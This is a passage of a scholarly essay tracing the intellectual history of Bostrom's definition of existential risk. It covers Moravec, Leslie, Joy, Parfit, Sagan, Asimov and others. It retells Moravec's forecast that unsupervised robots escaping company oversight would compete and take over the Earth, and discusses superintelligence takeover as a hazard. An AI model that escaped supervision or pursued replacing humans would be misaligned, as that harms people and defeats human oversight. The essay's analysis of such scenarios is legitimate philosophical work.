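Joy wanted to give up some technologies partly because he feared that intelligent robots would replace us. Hans Moravec also expected robots to replace us, but he looked forward to it. Bostrom's definition leaves open which of them was right. It covers "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than *Homo sapiens*, so our species could die out without an existential disaster if the right sort of machines took our place.

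Bostrom doesn't say why he chose this phrase. He had read Moravec but cites him only on computing power and superintelligence, so the idea of allowing for machine successors may have come from elsewhere, perhaps the *Transhumanist Declaration*.

The phrase "Earth-originating" excludes aliens. Bostrom lists being killed by an extraterrestrial civilization among the whimpers, and makes no exception for aliens who are conscious, happy and wise. Yet machines with the same qualities could replace us without a disaster if they were built on Earth. He gives no reason for treating the two differently. One possible reason is that the aliens would have existed anyway, so our disappearance would leave the universe with one fewer civilization.

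### Moravec's case for succession

In *Superhumanism* (1995), an interview for *Wired*, Moravec told the science fiction writer Charles Platt that by about 2040 robots would do every job better than people, and taxes on automated companies would support everyone from birth. Some companies would move their operations into space. If one of them went bankrupt, nobody would supervise its machines, and they would compete, improve themselves and eventually want the Earth for their own purposes. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, but he expected the takeover to be quick and painless.

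Moravec regarded the robots that would replace us as "a continuation of us", not as our demise. He said they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents' generation. Most people accept that their descendants will run the world and may live very differently. Adoptive parents already pass on a great deal to children who don't share their DNA, and if what matters about us is our knowledge, curiosity and affection, it's hard to see why the descendants who inherit these things must have our DNA.

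Moravec had believed since high school that a mind needn't be made of flesh. When another student said that no machine could be truly human, he suggested replacing somebody's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job. If the person behaves the same throughout, there is no obvious step at which they stop being human. This is a good argument that a machine copy of a brain could have a mind. It is a weaker argument that the robots in Moravec's forecast would have minds, because they descend from cleaning machines and needn't work like brains.

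Moravec also thought it was dangerous for humans to stay as they are, because sooner or later a comet, an incurable disease or a change in the sun would wipe them out, whereas radically altered beings might survive. He therefore saw replacement partly as a way to avoid extinction. In *The Universal Robot*, he writes that humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or shaken off some of its inherited limitations, depending on your point of view.

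The comparison with children is weakest for the takeover, because children don't usually cause their parents' deaths. Moravec expected the robots to keep many of our values, since people would program the first ones. But in his story, the machines that replace us are the ones that escaped supervision and then competed for resources. The values we gave them might not survive that competition, just as human values might not survive among Hanson's uploads.

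Moravec was also inconsistent about consent. He told Platt that people would choose their robots freely, one purchase at a time, but he also said that "progress is inflicted on people". Even if people freely bought robots for tasks such as cleaning, that wouldn't mean they had agreed to be replaced.

### What Leslie and Joy thought would be lost

Platt reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought Moravec's *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Leslie and Joy had more specific objections.

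In February 1996 Leslie wrote that several researchers thought it might be good if computers replaced all humans, since computers could be happier and longer-lived as well as smarter. At least one expert, whom Leslie doesn't name, had announced that he was working towards this. Leslie replied that it was "far from clear" that computers would ever be conscious, however smart they became. Without consciousness they couldn't enjoy anything or have lives worth living, so replacing people with them would end the enjoyment that people get from life.

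Leslie objected to replacement because he was not sure the machines would be conscious, not because he wanted to defend the human species. He believed that adding happy lives makes the world better, so he would have some reason to welcome the machines if he became convinced that they would be conscious and happier than us. But his doubt makes replacement a terrible gamble, because if the machines were not conscious, nobody would be left to discover the mistake.

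Moravec had no real answer to this. He told Platt that a robot could act as if it were conscious and claim that it was, and nobody could prove otherwise. Such a claim is poor evidence if a programmer put it there. Harris describes a better test from the philosopher Michael Scriven, who in 1960 proposed teaching a robot English, teaching it not to lie, and then asking whether it has feelings. But even an honest robot might be wrong about itself, and philosophers still disagree about whether a robot could ever have feelings. Daniel Dennett argued that machine consciousness is possible in principle because we are made of tiny unconscious mechanisms ourselves, but Searle disagreed.

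Joy's objection was different and would apply even if the machines were conscious. He doubted that people who moved into machines would still be themselves, or even human. He thought a robot's existence probably wouldn't resemble ours in any sense we understand, and that robots "would in no sense be our children".

Joy doesn't explain what would make something our child. He can't just mean shared genes, because adopted children are our children too. He may have valued a way of life that depends on having a human body, growing up, needing other people and eventually dying, all of which a contented machine might lack. Moravec could answer that our successors would find other things to value, but that would confirm Joy's fear that the things he loved would be gone.

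### Becoming the successors ourselves

Transhumanists hoped people could become posthuman themselves, instead of having to choose between staying as they were and making way for robots. In a note to the 2002 paper, Bostrom describes posthumans as enhanced beings "that we might one day be able to become". He says a successful upload would keep the original person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. In his later "Letter from Utopia", a posthuman introduces itself to a present-day reader as "one of your possible futures" (quoted from Qualia Computing's repost of the 2010 version).

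In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) says it seems to make "no fundamental moral difference" whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. On his view, replacement by machines would be a disaster if none of them were conscious beings whose welfare matters, because a world like that would be worthless. He therefore agrees with Moravec that the material is unimportant, and with Leslie that consciousness is essential.

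Bostrom published the essay two years after the paper on existential risk, but he probably held this view earlier. In 2004 he told a mailing list that the essay had sat half-written since 2001, and the 2002 paper cites it as a working paper.

### Four ways to be replaced

Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss Moravec's claim that machines would be our descendants, but its wording shows whether replacement by machines would count as a disaster in each of four cases. In the first two, no biological humans remain.

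| What takes over | Result under the 2002 text | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious machines that share our values | No existential disaster | "Earth-originating intelligent life" |
| Unconscious machines that flourish | A shriek, or extinction if they aren't "life" | "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable" |
| One upload that rules everyone | A shriek | "only a tiny part of what would have been possible and desirable" |
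| Beings that slowly lose play and consciousness | A whimper | "the complete disappearance of the things we value" |

The first case isn't a bang, because intelligent life from Earth continues, and it isn't a crunch, because a crunch requires human life to go on. If the machines keep our values and have room to pursue them, it isn't a shriek or a whimper either. Strictly, this would be true even if the machines had killed everybody, though machines that shared our values would be unlikely to do that. Bostrom could still condemn the killing as mass murder. But if his looser phrase "humankind as a whole" refers to our species, the first case is a disaster.

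How to classify the second case depends on whether unconscious machines count as life. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of *Mind Children*, Brad Leithauser says that Moravec foresees an empire of inorganic life alongside the organic one. If unconscious machines are part of that empire, intelligent life has survived, and the outcome is a shriek because a busy economy that nobody experiences contains almost nothing desirable. If they aren't alive, the outcome is extinction. Both outcomes are disasters, provided that nothing has value without consciousness.

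Bostrom's examples support both answers. He classes a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculator as a bang, so he apparently doesn't count the machine as surviving intelligent life. But in a note to the crunches, he says a superintelligence that held humanity back forever would be a shriek, unless it was too limited to count as "some form of posthumanity". So a sufficiently advanced machine can apparently be posthuman even if no person ever became it.

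The ruling upload in the third case began as a human, which makes it a closer continuation of us than Moravec's robots. Bostrom still calls its rule a shriek, because the world would reflect the preferences of one egoist. He doesn't object to a single ruler as such, and his description wouldn't apply if the upload were generous and let everybody else flourish. His 2004 essay even includes a world dictatorship among the forms a singleton could take.

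### How evolution could empty the future

The fourth case comes from the appendix to the 2002 paper, where minds that can quickly copy themselves compete until the "hobbyists", and perhaps consciousness, disappear. Bostrom first warns against the idea that evolution naturally leads to better things. Evolution produced minds on Earth, but that is weak evidence about where it usually leads, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where it had produced them.

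Uploads and machines wouldn't need the fifteen years or so that people take to reach reproductive age, and they could redesign themselves before a competitor overtook them. Bostrom considers the objection that play evolved even though it looks unproductive. He answers that play presumably helped our ancestors, and that nothing guarantees future conditions will favor anything we care about.

He distinguishes two ways the hobbyists could lose. They may die out if their rivals can take their property, or they may survive but own a shrinking share of total wealth that keeps growing, if property rights are almost perfectly secure. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two groups start equally rich, and that the hobbyists' wealth grows by 1 per cent a year and their rivals' by 2 per cent. After 500 years the hobbyists have about 145 times their original wealth, but less than 1 per cent of the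 total.

In 2002 Bostrom says this second outcome "may or may not qualify as a whimper", depending on how much potential is lost. But in 2004 he calls it a disaster even if the hobbyists' numbers never fall, because their rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served more meaningful purposes. The hobbyists in his example still end up far better off than they started, so the outcome is a disaster only compared with what might have happened instead.

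The 2004 essay also shows that play and consciousness could disappear separately. In one scenario, uploads find it efficient to hire specialized modules for arithmetic, then for language, and eventually for personal decisions. The most competitive systems may end up as collections of modules with no conscious mind among them. Bostrom compares them to companies, which can be complex and capable without feeling anything beyond what the people in them feel. In the other, the workers are still conscious, but selection has left them only repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

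One hope is that art and humour would survive as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail signals strength because a weak peacock couldn't sustain one, and people may tell jokes or write poems to show their abilities in a similar way. Bostrom replies that many such displays help animals attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need to do, and that an auditor could check an upload's abilities more efficiently. He adds that some displays, such as publicly destroying wealth to gain prestige, have no value in themselves.

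Moravec had described similar competition among machines in space and told Platt that almost everything happening there would be "meaningful". Bostrom answers people who trust evolution in this way with the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The plague would have proved fitter than the mammals, but its victory still wouldn't be good. He says there is no strong reason to assume either that evolution will go wrong or that it won't, so the whimper is a possibility worth guarding against.

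### What "desirable" leaves open

Bostrom admits that we can't identify shrieks unless we know what is desirable, and he offers no theory of what that is. He also leaves open whether a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive. If it must, even the first case becomes a shriek when the machines replace us before most of us have had a chance to join them.

The obvious criticism is that the definition's neutral wording obscures a contested ideal. Almost everybody wants to protect intelligent life, but many would be horrified to learn that a world without humans might count as protecting it. Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that two people can agree that we should avoid human extinction while one means *Homo sapiens* and the other includes any suitable descendants. The second person might be working to create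 the beings that would replace *Homo sapiens*.

Bostrom replies that some scenarios would be shrieks "under most reasonable interpretations" of what is desirable. This answer works well for the selfish upload, because people who value pleasure, freedom, knowledge or friendship all have reason to object to a world arranged around one egoist. It works fairly well for unconscious machines, although somebody who valued complexity for its own sake might find something to admire. It doesn't help with conscious machines that share our values, because Joy and Moravec could both be reasonable and still disagree about them. The wording fits Moravec's view there simply because Bostrom wrote "intelligent life" instead of "human beings".

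The phrase "the things we value" has a similar difficulty. A medieval monk might have seen a prosperous society without religion as the loss of everything that mattered, and most people today wouldn't treat his judgment as final. Our successors might likewise abandon some of our values for good reasons. In 2004 Bostrom asked what we would favour "upon reflection", which leaves room for our values to improve. But he didn't explain how to tell an improvement from the gradual loss he feared.

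### Extinction with and without successors

Torres shows that whether replacement by machines counts as human extinction depends on the meaning of "human". On one definition, human extinction has happened if humans existed at one time and none exist later. If "humanity" means intelligent life that originated on Earth, a superintelligence could kill every one of us without causing human extinction, because the superintelligence would count as part of humanity. Torres says such an event would be more like genocide than omnicide, the murder of everyone.

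The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Torres quotes, use a narrower definition that counts our descendants, biological or not, as human only if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. If moral status requires consciousness, unconscious machines would not count as human, and being replaced by them would be extinction. The 2002 definition has no such condition, so Bostrom has to rely on the words "potential" and "desirable" to explain what is wrong with a world of unconscious machines.

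Torres then distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only the process can be bad. If a superintelligence persuaded everyone not to have children, and our species died out over 120 years without coercion, nothing bad would have happened on these views. If it killed everyone violently, that would be the worst possible catastrophe because it would have the most victims. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is also bad, and may be much worse than the deaths. Pro-extinctionists think the absence would be an improvement, though most oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

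Torres, who mostly holds an equivalence view, would therefore judge a replacement by how it happened, whereas under Bostrom's definition what matters is what comes afterwards. The difference is greatest if conscious machines with good values kill everyone. That would be the worst possible catastrophe on Torres's view, but not an existential disaster under Bostrom's definition.

In a note, Torres suggests that we might classify some versions of transhumanism as pro-extinctionist if "human" means our species. The label fits the researchers Leslie described, who thought it might be good if computers replaced all of us. It is a worse fit for transhumanists who only want people to be free to change, because anybody who preferred to stay human could.

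The idea that people might give up biological reproduction still has supporters. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) reports a researcher's account of a recent Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because people could now upload their minds instead. If everyone did this willingly, and the uploads were conscious and free, *Homo sapiens* would go extinct without an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense. An equivalence theorist might find nothing bad in this, though Joy would still think we had lost our humanity.

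## Whether anyone had counted the lost future before

If humanity's absence is bad in addition to the deaths that lead to it, someone has to say what would be missing. Bostrom calls it "potential". Several writers had described this loss before 2002, most of them because they worried about nuclear war, but he cites none of them on this point.

Worry about a lost future is fairly recent. According to Hear This Idea's summary of an interview with the historian, *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, most Western thinkers used to assume that nobody could destroy value. Aristotle thought people had probably perfected each art and science many times and lost it again, so no collapse would be final. Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the planets we can see has inhabitants. If minds like ours are common, the universe loses little when one species dies out.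 Extinction seemed a much greater loss once people believed that we might be alone and that nothing guaranteed a second attempt.

### Sidgwick on refusing to have children

Beard and Torres trace the modern argument to the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who they report thought that, for a utilitarian, human extinction would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Sidgwick made the remark while discussing celibacy in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. He called it a crime for everybody to refuse to have children, but thought an individual could innocently stay celibate because there was no danger of too many people doing the same.

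This makes the remark a better precedent. If everyone stopped having children, humanity would die out without anybody being killed, so the crime can't be the deaths.

Sidgwick thought a population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. Suppose a population could grow from a billion people with 10 units of happiness each to two billion with 6 units each. The total would rise from 10 billion to 12 billion, so Sidgwick would prefer the larger population even though its members are less happy. An empty world has a total of zero. He also thought that people's happiness counts equally whenever they live, including in the distant future.

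Sidgwick's rule also implies that a permanent fall in population or happiness could be nearly as bad as extinction. But his remark is only about extinction, and he did not estimate how many future people there might be.

### Nuclear war and the unborn

Nuclear weapons made the subject more urgent. In 1973 the astronomer Ernst Öpik, whom Hear This Idea quotes, warned against securing peace for one generation at the expense of "thousands of future generations which never will behold the light of day". The journalist Jonathan Schell went much further in *The Fate of the Earth*, which began as three essays in *The New Yorker*. On the first page, Schell (1982) writes that nuclear weapons grew out of history, "yet they threaten to end history".

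In the second essay, "The Second Death", the first death is that of everybody alive, and the second is that of humankind, including everyone who would otherwise have been born. Schell separates them by imagining two disasters. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive and may eventually repopulate the Earth. In the other, a chemical sterilizes everybody but does no other harm, so the species dies out without anyone's life being shortened.

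Schell called this a loss for a different reason than Sidgwick did. He borrowed the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of a common world that people inherit from earlier generations and pass on to later ones. Much of what we do in art, science and politics would lose its point if nobody came after us. This explains why the prospect of extinction harms people alive now, whether or not they care about total happiness. It explains less about an extinction nobody foresaw, because people would have kept finding their work worthwhile until the end.

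Schell also argued that we have no right to gamble with extinction even if it is unlikely, because the stakes are infinite and a fraction of infinity is still infinity. Bostrom's remark that even a 1 per cent chance would deserve serious attention is similar but more careful. If the stakes were infinite, a 1 per cent risk would be as bad as a 50 per cent risk, and there would be no point in reducing the risk from 50 per cent to 1. The social scientist Brian Martin complained that Schell would introduce a worst case as a possibility and then reason as though it were certain, a mistake that the argument from infinity encourages.

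### Sagan's 500 trillion

Carl Sagan put a number on the lost future. In the early 1980s, he and his colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities might darken and freeze much of the Earth. This made it more plausible that a nuclear war could kill everyone. Some people thought the finding hardly changed the stakes, because they considered everyone's death only about ten times as bad as the several hundred million deaths experts had previously expected. Sagan (1983) replied that this comparison left out all the people who would never be born.

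He assumed that the population would stay constant, that people would live for about 100 years, and that humanity would last about ten million years, which he considered typical for a successful species. He didn't state the population size, but his answer implies about five billion.

1. Ten million years divided by 100 years is 100,000 lifetimes.
2. 100,000 lifetimes × 5 billion people = 500 trillion people.
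3. 500 trillion is a million times as many as the 500 million who might die in a smaller war.

The result changes in proportion to each assumption. If humanity would otherwise have lasted only a million years, the figure is 50 trillion, and extinction is still 100,000 times worse than the smaller war. Sagan's point therefore depends on whether we should count people who don't exist yet, not on the exact numbers. He offers no argument for counting them beyond saying that he would be sure to include them.

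Sagan, who called extinction "the undoing of the human enterprise", thought numbers were only one measure of the loss. He also mentioned the loss of culture, science, and the significance of our ancestors' lives, since they had contributed to a future that would never arrive.

All of this concerns extinction. Sagan knew there might be survivors, and in an October 1983 magazine article, which Beard and Torres quote, he said the human population might fall "to prehistoric levels, or less". But he didn't ask how many of the 500 trillion future people would be lost if the population never recovered.

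### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known version of the argument comes from Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher. On the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expects most people to think the opposite.

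His reason is that civilization is only a few thousand years old, while the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole period were a day, civilization so far would take up less than a second. This history could resume after a war only if some people survived.

Parfit doesn't count people. With Sagan's figures of 5 billion people now and 500 trillion later, his comparison looks like this.

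| What we count | Lost between peace and 99 per cent dead | Lost between 99 per cent dead and everyone dead |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the war only | 4.95 billion | 50 million |
| Future people too, if the survivors recover at once | 4.95 billion | About 500 trillion |
| Future people too, if the population stays at 50 million | About 495 trillion | About 5 trillion |

In the first row, the first difference is 99 times as large as the second. In the second row, the second difference is about 100,000 times as large as the first, which matches Parfit's conclusion that the second is greater. But in the third row, the first difference is again 99 times as large as the second, because the survivors have already lost nearly all of the future.

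So Parfit's conclusion holds only if the survivors rebuild. If they never do, the second outcome is what Bostrom calls a crunch, and it is almost as bad as the third. Parfit's reasoning leads naturally to the second half of Bostrom's definition, but he doesn't extend it that far in his comparison.

Parfit says two groups should agree with him. Utilitarians like Sidgwick would regret the lost happiness. Others think the mere sum of happiness has little value, and care more about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would still think extinction terrible, because the greatest achievements in these areas are probably yet to come. A permanent dark age would also prevent those achievements, however many people lived through it.

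Either way, the loss of the future is bad only if that future would be worth having. Parfit returned in 2011 to the question of whether the good in human history would outweigh the suffering. He believed that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that this is much weaker than saying they will. Someone who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness can accept all of Sagan's arithmetic and still conclude that extinction would be better than survival.

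### Surviving with less

Schell, Sagan and Parfit wrote about extinction because nuclear war made it seem possible. Novelists had been more interested in what might go wrong if humanity survived. Bostrom cites one of them, Aldous Huxley, for a scenario in which a world government permanently stops humanity from reaching a posthuman level.

In Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), people are healthy, young-looking and nearly always content. The government breeds them for their jobs, gives them a drug for their bad moods and suppresses any science that might disrupt this system. A ruler bans a paper on biology because it might lead people to think that the purpose of life is to deepen consciousness and enlarge knowledge rather than to maintain happiness.

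Huxley's novel is a precedent for the second half of the definition. Nobody has to die for the loss to occur, and most of the people who suffer it don't know that anything is missing. But Huxley doesn't claim that such a world would be as serious a disaster as extinction. He is also horrified by what technology has made of people, not by their having stayed human. A reader could easily take the novel as a warning against the posthuman future that Bostrom wanted to protect.

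At least one admirer of Alfred Korzybski, a Polish nobleman injured in the First World War, has made a more ambitious claim, that his *Manhood of Humanity* (1921) was the first book to analyse existential risks as a general category. Korzybski called human beings "time-binders" because each generation can build on the knowledge of the last. He thought science grows geometrically while law and other institutions grow only arithmetically. If both start at one, and in each generation science doubles while law gains one unit, then after five generations science is at 32 and law at 6. Korzybski thought the strain from this gap would eventually destroy the social equilibrium, and people would readjust their institutions through war or revolution.

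Korzybski certainly had an idea of human potential, and he thought people were wasting it. But in this argument the violence brings institutions up to date, and then the process can start again. A disaster that recurs isn't permanent, so in Bostrom's terms it is endurable. Korzybski was also describing one cause of upheaval, not a general class of threats to the human future. Joy's complaint that technology changes much faster than culture is closer to Korzybski than anything in Bostrom's definition is, though there is no evidence that Joy got it from him.

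The nearest precedents for grouping the two kinds of loss come from Bostrom's own circle. They are the Declaration of 1998 and Hanson's suggestion that civilizations might either destroy themselves or permanently ban colonization.

### Whether the 2002 view is utilitarian

Beard and Torres argue that Bostrom's view rests on transhumanism and total utilitarianism, the theory that we should make the sum of well-being as large as possible, if necessary by creating more happy people. Someone who holds both views has reason to put extinction and permanent stagnation in the same category, since either would prevent vast numbers of enhanced beings from enjoying very good lives.

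They are right about transhumanism, because Bostrom defines a crunch as a failure to reach posthumanity. The evidence for total utilitarianism in the 2002 paper is weaker. In one passage, Bostrom says that past wars and plagues haven't significantly affected "the total amount of human suffering or happiness", the measure a total utilitarian would use. He also argues for maxipok on the grounds that the "negative utility" of an existential disaster is enormous.

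But Bostrom repeatedly stops short of adopting the theory. He says the harm is much greater "if we take into account the welfare of future generations", and that the size of the increase depends on how much we discount future benefits, but he doesn't choose a rate. Discounting, which economists often do, means counting a benefit for less the later it comes. If we discount Sagan's 500 trillion future people by 1 per cent a year, with 50 million births a year, they count for as much as about 5 billion people today, so extinction is only about twice as bad as the deaths alone. Parfit argued against this kind of discounting, and a total utilitarian would normally reject it too.

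Bostrom also leaves open what makes a future desirable and whether it must include the people now alive. A total utilitarian would not need to leave the second question open, because in that theory it doesn't matter whether the happy people of the future are us or others. He describes maxipok as a rule of thumb because "there clearly are other moral objectives" besides preventing disaster.

A utilitarian who cares only about happiness would find little wrong with the daily lives of the characters in Huxley's *Brave New World*, and could object only that a posthuman population might be much larger or happier. Bostrom calls the scenario a crunch without making that comparison. Someone who values knowledge or freedom for its own sake would not need the comparison to agree with him.

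Bostrom does seem to have thought about the numbers. He mentions in the paper that the part of the universe we could colonize is finite, and he thanks the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković for comments. In 2002, Ćirković published an enormous estimate of the lives lost by delaying colonization in the same journal. Bostrom may well have had total utilitarian reasons of his own, but the definition doesn't require them, and a reader can accept it for Parfit's second set of reasons instead.

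### "Astronomical Waste"

The calculation Beard and Torres have in mind appeared a year later, after Bostrom had moved to Oxford. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asks how many lives we lose by being slow to colonize the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He makes two estimates, one for minds running on computers and one for biological people.

| | Computer minds | Biological people |
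|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| Resources around each star | 10⁴² operations a second | Room for 10¹⁰ people |
| Needed for each mind | 10¹⁷ operations a second | – |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | About 10²⁹ | Over 10¹³ |

Even the lower estimate, more than ten trillion lives a second, would add up to more than Sagan's figure of 500 trillion people in less than a minute.

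Bostrom concludes that a standard utilitarian's first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk, although this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do is likely to delay colonization by more than a few decades. If the future lasts a billion years, one per cent of it is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

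The figures also give a utilitarian reason for treating a crunch as seriously as extinction. If ten billion people lived happily around our sun for ever but never went any further, they would use only one star out of ten trillion and, by Bostrom's lower estimate, lose all but that fraction of what was possible. Beard and Torres are right that total utilitarianism fits his definition very well, but they have to use an article from 2003 to show it.

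Bostrom also argues that people who value friendship, noble character or beauty should reach the same conclusion as utilitarians, provided that they don't count one person's welfare for less because many others are also doing well. He says the conclusion can survive "some degree" of discounting the future too, but the rate must be low. If colonization began in 10,000 years, a discount of 1 per cent a year would make 10³⁸ lives worth less than one life today.

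The conclusion changes more for people who think we have no reason to create happy lives, only to benefit those who exist now or will exist anyway. If none of us lives long enough to see space colonized, each of the world's six billion people would lose about 40 years of life on average to extinction. Bostrom compares that loss with world poverty and disease, and calls preventing it very important but not completely dominating. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that some of us will live to enjoy the colonized universe, we stand to lose far more, but we also have a reason to hurry, because people who die of old age in the meantime will miss it. Bostrom had declined to settle this question about people now alive in his 2002 paper, and he still doesn't settle it, but he shows how much the conclusion depends on it.

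Bostrom used the title to mean the loss caused by delay, but many later writers generally use it to mean the loss caused by extinction, according to an online encyclopedia entry called *Astronomical waste*.

### From Parfit to Bostrom

The later article, *Astronomical Waste*, doesn't cite Parfit or Sagan either, so it doesn't show whether Bostrom took the argument from them. Leslie is the most interesting possible link between Parfit and Bostrom. In acknowledgements dated 12 September 1983, Parfit lists him among six people who sent very helpful comments on drafts of the whole book. Unless Parfit added the comparison at the last minute, Leslie read it before it was published. Thirteen years later, Leslie wrote the chapter on the ethics of extinction that Bostrom refers readers to. Leslie also commented on Bostrom's draft.

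That route is plausible, but no document shows that the argument took it. In 1983, Leslie had published his own paper against letting life become extinct, so he didn't need to learn from Parfit that lost future lives matter. He may even have influenced Parfit.

Parfit's ideas could also have reached Bostrom in other ways. The philosopher Peter Singer commented on Parfit's draft, and the 2002 paper thanks Singer for discussions. John Broome, whose help Parfit praised even more warmly than Leslie's, commented on Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom could also have read Parfit's book himself. The New York Review of Books calls it "immensely influential" and says it launched population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist. A philosopher interested in human extinction would have had trouble avoiding it.

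In a 2013 article in *Global Policy*, Bostrom wrote that "many theories of value" give us reason to reduce existential risk. This time he quoted Parfit's three outcomes. He introduced them as a similar point to his own but did not say when he had first come across them.

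## Whether anyone had grouped these hazards before

Parfit needed only one hazard, nuclear war, to make his point about the lost future, while Bostrom's paper lists nineteen, plus an entry in each class for something unforeseen. Asimov and Leslie had already each written a book about the ways humanity might end, and journalists had been printing lists of them for years. Bostrom still found it surprising how little systematic work there was on such dangers, and complained that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly.

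### Asimov's five classes

Isaac Asimov, a biochemistry professor and science fiction writer, published *A Choice of Catastrophes* in 1979. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, call it the first non-fiction book to classify the full range of these disasters. A Kirkus Reviews article (1979) explains his five classes, and the book's chapter titles give examples.

| Class | What the disaster destroys | Examples |
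|---|---|---|
| First | Life anywhere in the universe | The universe runs down or collapses |
| Second | The solar system | Something hits the sun, or the sun becomes a red giant |
| Third | The Earth | Comets and asteroids; ice ages; loss of the magnetic field |
| Fourth | The human race | Infectious disease; nuclear war |
| Fifth | Civilization, with a few survivors | Exhausted resources; pollution; overpopulation |

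Asimov sorted disasters by how much they would destroy, regardless of cause. He also put the end of civilization in the same scheme as the end of humanity, 23 years before Bostrom did. His fifth class resembles Bostrom's crunches, and both men include the exhaustion of resources. But Bostrom's definition would count such a disaster as endurable if the survivors could eventually rebuild, however miserable their lives were in the meantime.

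The two schemes differ most over the end of the universe. Asimov puts it in his highest class of catastrophe. Bostrom says it would be misleading to count it as an existential risk, because a civilization that lasted until the stars burned out could have achieved a good part of what was possible. It may be the best ending we can hope for. Bostrom's focus on potential therefore excludes some catastrophes from his category as well as adding others.

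Asimov also gave far more room to natural hazards. In the 1981 paperback of *A Choice of Catastrophes*, the universe, the sun and the Earth take up eleven of the fifteen chapters and nearly two-thirds of the pages. According to Kirkus Reviews, though, he expected most of these hazards to take thousands or billions of years, and thought people had to deal now with nuclear war and the threats to civilization. Bostrom also thought the pressing dangers were man-made, but he doesn't cite Asimov, and nothing else shows that he had read the book.

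### Lists for general readers

The list in *Discover* is a more certain source, because Bostrom refers readers to it. *20 Ways the World Could End* (Powell and Martindale, 2000) divides the dangers into natural disasters, human-triggered disasters, wilful self-destruction and greater forces directed against us. It opens with the doomsday argument. The magazine reissued the list as *How the World Ends* (Powell and Martindale, 2023).

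The twenty dangers vary widely in severity. A black hole passing through the solar system might throw the Earth into deep space, with a few decades' warning at most. An asteroid half a mile wide might end civilization, but humans would probably survive. The article also lists a reversal of the Earth's magnetic field, though it quotes a NASA scientist who says that previous reversals left no identifiable effects in the fossil record. Powell and Martindale never say how bad a disaster must be to count as the end of the world.

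They also include Moravec's prediction that people and machines will merge, but treat it as a matter of opinion whether that would end humanity or carry its evolution further. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" at least makes it possible to argue about the answer.

Newspapers had printed similar lists. In the *Independent*, Nicholson-Lord's *What's Going to Get You First?* (1997) listed doom scenarios and assessed how probable each one was, including the latest betting odds. Petranek gave a TED conference talk, *10 ways the world could end* (2002), the month before Bostrom's paper appeared. By then, lists that combined asteroids, epidemics and runaway technology were familiar in popular science.

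Bostrom's sources also drew on one another. *Discover* cites Leslie, Drexler, Moravec and Joy, and Joy cites Leslie, Drexler and Moravec. So when Bostrom refers readers to Leslie, *Discover* and Joy in a single note, he is citing connected works, not three independent discoveries of the same dangers.

### The eleven bangs and the earlier lists

Leslie's list is the closest to Bostrom's. In this table, a dash means that a list has no counterpart.

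| Bostrom's bangs, 2002 | Asimov, 1979 | Leslie, 1996 | *Discover*, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | – | Nanotechnology | Nanotechnology |
| 2. Nuclear holocaust | Nuclear war | Nuclear war | Global war |
| 3. Shutdown of a simulation | – | – | Waking from a dream (loosely) |
| 4. Badly programmed superintelligence | Computers (loosely) | Computers (loosely) | Robots take over (loosely) |
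| 5. Engineered biological agent | Recombinant DNA (loosely) | Biological warfare; genetic engineering | Biotech disaster |
| 6. Gray goo | – | Nanotechnology | Nanotechnology |
| 7. Something unforeseen | – | Two entries for the unknown | – |
| 8. Physics disasters | – | A new big bang in a laboratory; a phase transition | Particle accelerator mishap |
| 9. Naturally occurring disease | Infectious disease | Disease | Global epidemics |
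| 10. Asteroid or comet impact | Asteroids and comets | Asteroids and comets | Asteroid impact |
| 11. Runaway global warming | Melting and flooding (loosely) | Greenhouse warming | Global warming |

Ten of the eleven bangs have some counterpart in Leslie's list. The exception is the shutdown of a simulation we live in, which comes from Bostrom's own work. He also lists nanotechnology as two separate hazards.

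Leslie's list, as reproduced in Times Higher Education, has 27 entries if we include the four dangers from philosophy. Twelve of them match a bang. Bostrom handles the other fifteen in different ways:

- He mentions seven, at least roughly, and sets them aside as too unlikely: volcanic eruptions, supernovae, other astronomical explosions, pollution, religious threats, unwillingness to have children, and Schopenhauer's pessimism.
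- He moves annihilation by extraterrestrials to the whimpers, because he imagines aliens conquering a civilization so large that the conquest would take a long time.
- He uses thinning of the ozone layer as his example of a global harm that humanity could endure.
- He covers the prisoner's dilemma, though not by name, in his remarks on arms races.
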